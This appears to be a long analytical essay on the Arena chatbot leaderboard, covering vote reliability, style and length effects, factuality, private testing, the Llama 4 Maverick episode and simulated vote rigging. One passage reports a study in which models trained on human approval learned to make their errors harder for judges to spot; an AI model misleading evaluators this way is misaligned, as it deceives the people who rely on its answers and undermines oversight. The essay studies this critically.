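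Treating each freelance project as a battle between the agent and the human professional puts the two results on one scale. Under the rating formula, Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate puts it about 61 points below the professional, and Opus 5.5's 21% rate puts it about 230 points below. Fable 5.2 would then lead Opus 5.5 by 169 points, instead of trailing it by 5. This is only an illustration, because the index counts a draw with the professional as a success and the two leaderboards don't always run a model at the same reasoning setting, but neither qualification comes close to explaining a difference that large.

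Ordinary users do notice a difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 when they give them longer jobs, so casual judgement does not seem to be enough to explain why Arena scores differ from ability tests. Arena's agent board also depends largely on ordinary users, and in November its estimate of a model's effect on working sessions was 27.4% ± 3 for Fable 5.2 and 19.1% ± 2.1 for Opus 5.5. The gap was widest in the balance of praise and complaint, at 69% for Fable and 41% for Opus. Users confirmed that a task had succeeded at rates of 23% and 19%, with overlapping margins of error.

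The web development board doesn't separate Fable 5.2 (1822) from Opus 5.5 (1820). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was clearly ahead of Fable 5.2 on the text board, which it led with 1527 ± 10, but clearly behind it on the web development board, with 1769 ± 15. Both boards use anonymous paired votes, so the reversal must come from what visitors ask for, who the visitors are, or the models' settings.

The same two models are much further apart in chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports ratings from Game Arena, a separate set of benchmarks in which models play board games against each other. Gemini 4 Carbon had a chess rating of 1648 and Fable 5.2 had 1315. That 333-point lead gives Carbon an expected score of about 87%, counting a draw as half a win. Carbon's 25-point lead on the text board means it should win about 54% of decisive votes.

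Part of the chess gap probably comes from effort, since Carbon generated more than seven times as much text per move as Fable 5.2. Chess is also a narrow skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from one of Google's cheaper lines of models, was second with 1459, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and every Claude model among the top ten. The chess table is therefore no substitute for the text board as a measure of capability. But the two tables and the freelance results together show that models visitors can barely tell apart can differ greatly in ability.

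Everyday prompts give a stronger model few chances to outperform a weaker one. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025, involving 105 models. They had another AI model score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy affected the vote when the answers were otherwise alike. Improving a bad answer affected visitors' votes much more than improving a good one. An answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 73% of the time, but an answer that scored 10 beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time.

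Only 9% of the variation in accuracy was between models. The rest was between answers from the same model, so a single battle is weak evidence of which model is generally more accurate. This is a much smaller problem for a score based on thousands of votes, but the variation within models helps explain why even a real difference in ability changes the win rate so little. The models in this data are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 presumably answer even more of visitors' questions well, which would make the effect stronger.

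### Usefulness in conversation

Defenders of Arena can reply that it measures how useful a model is in conversation, which ability tests miss. This reply has considerable merit, because most people who use a chatbot want help with a letter or an explanation of something, and they don't phrase their requests as multiple-choice questions. Spangher and colleagues concede that their own index has this limitation, and they treat its agreement with Arena as reassurance that the questions are still worth asking. IT之家 prints a note above its tables that the rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

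Fradkin and colleagues give the reply some support. In their data, a model that scores ten points higher on the Artificial Analysis index wins only about 53% of the time when the answers are equally accurate and similar in style. (In a simpler version of the calculation, the effect of the index was about twice as large before they accounted for the answers' content and style.) They then simulated a service that knows each user's tastes, collects an answer from each of ten models, and shows the user the one that fits best. This service beat the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 65% of comparisons. Users could therefore be better served by models that do worse on tests, since the models the service chose had an average index score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

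The 65% is a prediction from a statistical model of past votes, and no one voted on the service's choices. Much of the gain came from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the service still won 61% of the time, so using different models added only about four percentage points in the simulation.

Their results also limit how far the reply supports a public ranking. If each simulated user had to pick one model for everything, 53% would do best with a different model from the one that suits the average user. So the top model on the text board may not be the most useful one for most visitors. A person choosing a chatbot could still use the board, mainly to rule models out. Finding out whether a model can do long, difficult work, harmful or not, requires watching it attempt work of that kind.

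## Experiments and vote data on what voters reward

A vote on Arena records which answer a visitor preferred, but not why. To find out what visitors reward, researchers have asked experts to judge the same pairs of answers, estimated how length and formatting affect votes, and checked the facts in the answers. Visitors do reward accuracy, but they also reward presentation and miss many mistakes.

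### Crowd votes compared with expert votes

In a 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues checked the crowd's votes against the judgments of experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. They used 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

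The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so two judges would often agree even if they chose independently. Against Llama 2, the crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81.2% of battles and the first expert did in 89.4%. By chance alone they would agree in

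0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

or about 75% of battles, if every judgement named a winner. The last column gives this figure for each pair of judges.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
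| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

On average, the crowd agreed with an expert about 6 percentage points more often than chance, and the experts agreed with each other about 7 points more often than chance. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the study can't show that the experts were more consistent than the crowd. But it shows that a single vote is weak evidence, even from someone who has checked the facts. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no right answer.

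The totals are more reassuring, since the crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo in each pairing, but the crowd gave it a smaller lead. Under the rating formula, the crowd's votes imply that GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 2 by 254 points, while the two experts' judgements imply leads of 370 and 329. Its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo was 203 points by the crowd's votes and 269 and 370 by the experts' judgements. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between crowd and experts to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

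Random mistakes would shrink the differences between models without changing their order, but mistakes that favour one kind of answer could change it. Both of these pairings were too lopsided to test for that.

### Length, formatting and tone

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading many of the model's battles, attributed the high rank to the model's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and to its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing slightly too many requests.

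LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control that August to measure the first of these effects. For every battle, a program counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each answer. It then divides the difference between the two counts by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 20/1020, or 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 20/60, or 0.33, because the same 20 tokens matter more between short answers. After putting the four measures on a common scale, the program adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

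log-odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

The program estimates the models' strengths and the four γ values together. Each model writes longer answers in some battles than in others, which helps the program estimate how much length affects the votes. The model's style-controlled score excludes that effect.

Length mattered most, with a γ of 0.249. Between two otherwise equal models, a one-unit advantage in length on the common scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 Arena points. The other three features added only 3 to 5 points per unit once the program accounted for length.

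| Model | Overall rank before and after | Rank on hard prompts before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest in this group, and Claude 3 Opus rose by about as much as GPT-4o mini fell. Adjusting for four simple counts produced these large changes in rank. Readers who took the original ranks as a measure of capability would have placed Grok-2 mini ten places above Claude 3 Opus, but it is eight places below in the adjusted ranking.

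The adjusted ranking could also be wrong because, as LMSYS acknowledged, the method relies on past votes rather than an experiment that varies only length. A model that works through a maths problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right, so style control may remove some credit for real ability as well as for padding.

Style control now appears to be the default on the text board. In August 2025, Arena noted that it was setting the search board to the ordinary formula, without style control, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that other boards already used style control.

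The four counts leave out tone, which Arena's *Sentiment Control* examined in April 2025. An AI model sorted answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a model with a 100-point lead in score. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

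When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways, so tone alone may be worth less than 100 points. Cheerfulness is also different from flattery, which means telling people what they want to hear about themselves or their opinions. Arena did not measure whether answers that wrongly agreed with a visitor won more votes.

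### Whether voters notice errors

Good presentation can help a wrong answer when people miss the error. In 2023, Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by asking crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge answers generated with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to spot. People had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. They approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained, although the model had become no better at the tasks. This is relevant to Arena because developers can train models on its votes. Both experiments used models that are now very old, and newer models make fewer obvious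 mistakes.

More recently, Fradkin and colleagues estimated how length and accuracy each affect votes. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one won 60% of the time, while an answer with an accuracy score of 10 beat one with a 7 57% of the time. If the two estimates are combined, the longer answer would win about 52% of decisive votes even if it scored 7 and the shorter one scored 10.

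No realistic amount of extra length would make up for a large error, such as an accuracy score of 1 or 2. Across its whole range, accuracy had a larger effect than any other factor in the analysis. It mattered less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, and there the perfect answer's share against the answer scoring 7 fell from 57% to 54%.

These are averages over people with different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though some of that may reflect errors by the AI judge. Tables helped an answer on average, but 42% of users preferred answers without them, and 46% disliked emoji. Only 9% preferred shorter answers. So even when style control removes the average effect of a table, some visitors still over-rate answers with tables and others under-rate them.

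Arena carried out a much larger check of facts in July 2026. Its program extracted every claim that it could check on the web from about 130,000 text battles, and search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The average answer made five such claims and 87% of them were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Visitors would have to look up all five claims to find the false ones, and few people do that before voting.

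Arena found only a weak positive correlation across models between preference scores and factuality. Most of the models that visitors liked best lost points when factuality counted for more. Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or stay level, while OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models tended to rise or stay level. Arena now offers a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%, but visitors have to switch it on.

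Visitors may care about the truth even though the correlation is weak. Arena measures the proportion of claims that are true, so a model can do well by saying little, and a short answer with one correct fact can outscore a thorough one with one error in ten claims. Visitors have good reason to prefer the thorough answer for many purposes. But someone who needs a model that rarely makes false statements can't identify one from the default ranking.

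### Charts and correctness in longer work

Those studies mostly concern chat. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on agents that analyse data, where a mistake can be hard to spot in a long report. Users upload a dataset and a question, two anonymous models each write and run code for an average of 12 minutes, and the user picks the better analysis. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

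Sun and colleagues estimated how strongly each of nine features of the analyses predicted the vote, after accounting for the competing models and the other eight features. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that an advantage of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 1.68 | 1.36 to 2.14 |
| Longer running time | 1.59 | 1.29 to 1.99 |
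| More tables | 1.58 | 1.34 to 1.91 |
| More files | 1.24 | 1.01 to 1.57 |
| More words | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.26 |
| More pages | 0.73 | 0.45 to 1.14 |

Longer reports won more often, but word count had no clear effect once the calculation included figures, tables and running time. A style adjustment designed for chat would therefore fit poorly here. Voters may have good reason to prefer figures and longer running times, since a chart can make a result much easier to understand and a longer run may include checks that the other analysis skipped. Users who gave a reason for their vote most often called the winner more complete (61%) or more accurate (48%).

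Sun and colleagues had three AI judges review 500 of the comparisons to see how far presentation and correctness diverged. Each judge agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 70% of comparisons, while the AI judges did so in 57% on average. The AI judges favoured analyses with more tool calls more often than people did.

In 37 cases, the AI judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these cases (40.5%), while the AI judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death or equipment failure, the human voter preferred the report with stronger charts. Two of the AI judges praised the other report for not treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the groups were the same.

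This suggests that attractive charts can outweigh correctness, but the evidence is weak. With only 37 cases, the 95% interval for the human figure runs from about 26% to 57%, so people may have been choosing at random. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, which made their own choices look better. A stronger test would plant known errors in reports and check whether the human and AI judges notice them.

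The ranking also depends on who judges. On the 500 comparisons, the ranking from human votes had rank correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the rankings from the three AI judges. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points in the human ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first when Sun and colleagues counted only votes that users had tagged "more accurate".

### Rising standards for unchanged models

Visitors' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for such a change in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only battles between models that had stayed the same, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and open-weight models with fixed weights. It compared later votes on each pair of models with earlier votes on the same pair, so better models joining the site could not directly affect the result.

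The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and, for the same pair of chatbots, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and seven signs of difficulty, the rise barely changed, at 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month. The public data did not include the text of the prompts, so these adjustments could have missed some increase in difficulty. Changes to the website and to how companies ran the models did not explain the rise either.

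Individual voters became harsher over time. Among network addresses that had voted over at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first vote. Chen and colleagues think people got used to better AI and came to expect more from all of it. They can't tell whether visitors wanted better answers or looked more closely for flaws, because both would produce the same votes.

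Over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but visitors' choices between the two answers were much steadier. The stronger model of a pair won about 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for the total change over that period extends at most 1.9 points in either direction. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023 and then partly recovered, but those early votes were few and covered a small set of models.

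The order of models is therefore more stable than any absolute judgment of their quality. Arena scores don't show whether a model's answers are good enough, and "both are bad" votes can't settle this, because voters might have rejected an answer in 2024 that they would have accepted a year earlier. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though models improved so much in between that an average model from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against one from the beginning.

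Rising standards can still affect scores if the program counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings. Suppose a stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes while those votes fall from 71% to 56% of the total, roughly the change in 2024. Its score including half-wins falls from 61.7% to 59.2%, and its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 65.

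A stable ranking can still be wrong. If visitors preferred longer answers to the same degree throughout 2024, the stronger model's share would have stayed just as flat.

### Who votes, and how refusals fare

Arena does not select its voters to represent the public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The site is much larger now, so its visitors are probably more varied, but they still choose whether to visit and vote. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, the most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes, or about 70 each. Removing these addresses' votes hardly changed the rise in "both are bad" votes, but that doesn't show whether it would have changed the ranking.

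Arena has tried to remove votes that carry little information. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it counts on the most repeated prompts, which excludes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it added a filter for people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. These filters improve the vote data, but they don't improve visitors' ability to judge answers about law or medicine.

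Chiang and colleagues sorted early prompts into 600 topics, none with more than about 1% of the total. The gap between models was much larger on some topics than on others. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of 30 sampled prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of 30 sampled prompts about films. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

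Few prompts call for a refusal. An automated filter flagged about 3% of early requests as unsafe. Chiang and colleagues said their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. When a model refuses a request, the voter is the person who made it. Arena reported in 2026 that answers that decline to give any information do badly with voters, even though they contain no false claims.

The figures from Chen and colleagues suggest the same thing. About 5% of the battles in their data were flagged for a refusal. Leaving those battles out lowers the share of "both are bad" votes from 17.1% to 16.6%, which implies a share of roughly 25% to 28% among the flagged battles. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because a request that makes one model refuse may also get a poor answer from another. The figures also don't show how often a refusal lost to a full answer.

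Even rare refusals could matter near the top of the board. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 3% of prompts and loses nine out of ten of those battles. Its win rate against the other is

0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.488

which puts it about 8 points behind, or roughly half the distance between first and tenth place on the text board in September 2026. Style control would not correct for this, at least in its original form. LMSYS mentioned in 2024 that the formula could include words associated with refusals, but the first version covered only length and formatting.

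Voters are right to penalize some refusals, such as when a model won't explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill". Other refusals are safeguards working as intended, and a vote against a refusal doesn't show which kind it was. The developer in the example could recover all 8 points by training its model to stop refusing. The model would rise in the ranking without becoming more capable, and if the refusals had been justified, it would also be easier to misuse.

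## Audits of the leaderboard and tests of how it can be gamed

Developers have good reason to train for visitors' votes. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that customers, investors and the developers themselves treat a high place on Arena as a sign of quality. In 2025, researchers audited the leaderboard, documented practices on the live site and accused it of favouring a few large companies. Others have used past votes to simulate how someone could rig the leaderboard, though these simulations show only what could happen.

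### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They combined Arena's published votes, past versions of the leaderboard, and prompts the site had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 because Arena leaves unreleased models out of its public data.

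The lead authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. Their co-authors came from universities and a non-profit institute. Arena also had an interest, since it was defending its own product.

The most serious charge concerned private testing, in which a developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how they scored, and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on the vision board, where visitors ask about images. The researchers found none from university labs. They identified each version's developer by asking the models themselves, so some attributions may be wrong.

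Arena did not deny the practice, but replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies enter more models because they build more. It also said that Cohere had tested nine versions since January 2025, counting vision models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four from Cohere, all entered as experiments for the audit.

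Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score from testing. The software developer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing. A company that tests dozens of versions and releases only the one with the best score has in effect reported its highest score.

### How much luck there is in the best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. Any one version has a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

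1 − 0.975²⁷ = 0.50

On average, the best of the 27 versions scores 2.0 standard errors above its true value. Arena's published margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the best version's score is too high by about one margin of error. The table gives the average excess for other numbers of versions. In 2026, a model with about 3,000 votes on the text board typically has a margin of 10 points. Cohere's test models had margins of about 21 points.

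| Equally good versions tested | Excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess with a margin of ±10 | Excess with a margin of ±21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 21 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 24 points |

Arena itself estimated an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table. It added that the excess disappears as new votes come in. If the winner of 27 tests starts with 3,000 votes and collects 27,000 more, the test votes make up a tenth of the total and about 1 point of the score is still due to luck. But developers announce their rankings on the day of release, when the excess is largest.

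In response to the audit, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 test votes still counted, about 6 of the 10 points would remain when Arena removed the label. Hays and colleagues note that private testing gives no such advantage if the ranking uses only votes cast after release.

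Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains but reported their size inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena correctly objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. But versions of a model in development do differ, because companies try out different kinds of training.

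Suppose that the typical difference in visitors' liking for the versions is 15 points, and that the standard error is 5. The best of 27 would then score above the average version by

2 × √(15² + 5²) = 32 points

About 28 of those points would reflect a real preference and would not fade with more votes. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a problem for anyone who reads the leaderboard as a measure of capability, because the company has picked the version that visitors like most, which may not be the most capable.

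Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the live site in March 2025. In one, they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was only noise. This is correct, since two identical models with these margins of error would differ by about 12 points on average, but it also means that noise alone can put four other models between identical copies.

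The other test used two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. Each did slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so visitors probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version for download. The fine print in Meta's documentation described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Users soon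 noticed that the released model did not write the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes on the leaderboard.

Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick and added the released version to the site, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version ranked 32nd, below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

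Luck is unlikely to explain the 30-place difference between the two Mavericks. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper, the first-place model beat the 20th-place model 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. If scores were at least as spread out in 2025, the two Mavericks differed by far more than the 10 to 20 points that the best of 27 versions would gain by chance.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a simpler explanation in an interview that Willison quoted. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had not been tuned this way. The votes cannot show whether the tuning also made the model more capable, but Meta is unlikely to have found a large gain in capability and then left it out of the model it released.

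Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions of its models. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The model's listed name included the word "Experimental", but the leaderboard carried no warning that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark test sets.

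Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human preference. Arena changed its policies to require fairer and more reproducible evaluations. It later confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before the release, as it had many other developers, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

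The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one developer, not named in the paper's summary, that tested 27 versions privately before making one public, which ranked second. Without the scores of the other 26, outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from tuning each version and how much from choosing among them.

### Unequal exposure and what the data is worth

Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. The most frequently shown model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The figure was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a startup. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. More battles don't raise a model's score by themselves, but they give its developer more data about what visitors ask.

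Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, whose developers share more than the weights. Proprietary models were therefore nearly twice as likely as the others to remain on the site. Some of this difference may reflect quality, because Arena's policy allowed it to retire a model when several developers offered better ones at the same or a lower price. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

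Retiring a model can also affect the ranking of the remaining models, because its old results still count but come from an earlier mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When one model was retired halfway through, the final order changed.

Deleting all of a model's results can have a large effect on other models' ranks in real data. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, deleted the most influential model from a set of Arena votes on 64 models. This removed 6% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places.

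According to the audit, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that the audit put the share for open models at only 8.8% because it left out models such as Llama, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The audit's shares for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the overall share.

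They disagree more about whether the split is unfair. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to the model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. Entering more versions also brings in more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

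To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version got the same amount of training, but the share of the training data that came from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave the models the MMLU exam.

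| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the audit's widely quoted 112% gain. Under the rating formula, that increase equals about 204 points. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show a gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair as to the size of the estimate, especially since the experiment used only one small model.

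It is a weaker objection to comparing the two columns. Training on Arena data made the answers much more appealing to the judge, while the model's score on academic questions stayed level or fell slightly. Some of the gain may be real skill at answering open-ended questions, which the other training data perhaps taught less well. The gain was still narrow, and it was not an increase in general knowledge.

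Some of the advantage may come from repeated questions. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so training a model on one month's prompts would include some of the next month's test. Arena's safeguards included removing duplicate prompts, which may have reduced this advantage. Singh and colleagues think developers probably do use Arena data to improve their rankings. Their experiment shows that this could work, but they had no access to the top-ranked companies' training data.

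### How few votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody tries to influence it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how many votes they would have to delete from a set of Arena data to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage, deleted the most important ones, and recalculated the scores. Deleting 0.003% of the votes, or about two out of 57,000, was enough.

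Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversed votes and to other kinds of competition, including professional basketball, where people often rank teams with the same type of formula.

| Data | Number of comparisons | Deletions that change first place | Reversals that change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena web development votes | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
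| MT-Bench, judged by people | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Basketball games between 50 teams | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

MT-Bench, a set of carefully written questions with expert judges, produced a much steadier ranking than the Arena text votes. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and better questions are the likely reason. But they also found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close together, so part of the difference may come from how far ahead the leader was. The basketball results support this second explanation, because games have objective winners, yet reversing 15 of more than 100,000 results would have put a different team on top.

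These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers chose which votes to change with full knowledge of the results. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 votes at random, the order barely moved. The ranking as a whole is therefore not mostly noise, but very few votes can decide first place when two models are nearly tied. Arena's rank spread already shows such ties. Producing a reversal in which the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average.

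### Rigging the votes, the prompts and the list of models

None of these studies shows that anyone has rigged the votes on the live board. Singh and colleagues did not look for dishonest voting, because they lacked the full records that would reveal it. Fleisig and colleagues tested several kinds of manipulation on their public set of 100,000 votes for 55 models but, for ethical reasons, not on the live site.

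| Method | Largest gain for any model |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Prompts chosen to suit the favoured model | 15 places |
| Extra models entered to hurt its rivals | 15 places |
| Extra models and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

The Arena formula ranks models in nearly the same order as the Borda count, an election rule well known to be vulnerable to dishonest votes and extra candidates. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documented both problems in Kiribati. Choosing the prompts, as with the Hungarian battles that lifted Reka Core, is a newer problem that may be harder to detect because every vote can be honest.

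Only nine of the 55 models gained more than 10 places from the combined method, and entering extra models alone usually raised a model by one to seven places. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 additional votes, a tenth of the data set, but many of the models needed fewer than 2,000 to gain two or three places.

They found that the number of votes required grows roughly in proportion to the size of the board. The live text board has more than 5 million votes, so the 2,000 would become about 100,000. Faking that many unnoticed would be hard, though perhaps not impossible for a well-funded organisation. Smaller boards, such as those for coding and search, are easier targets. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, earlier research on vote rigging found that just a few hundred votes could change the top of the Arena ranking. A model just behind its rivals needs far fewer votes than one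 well below them.

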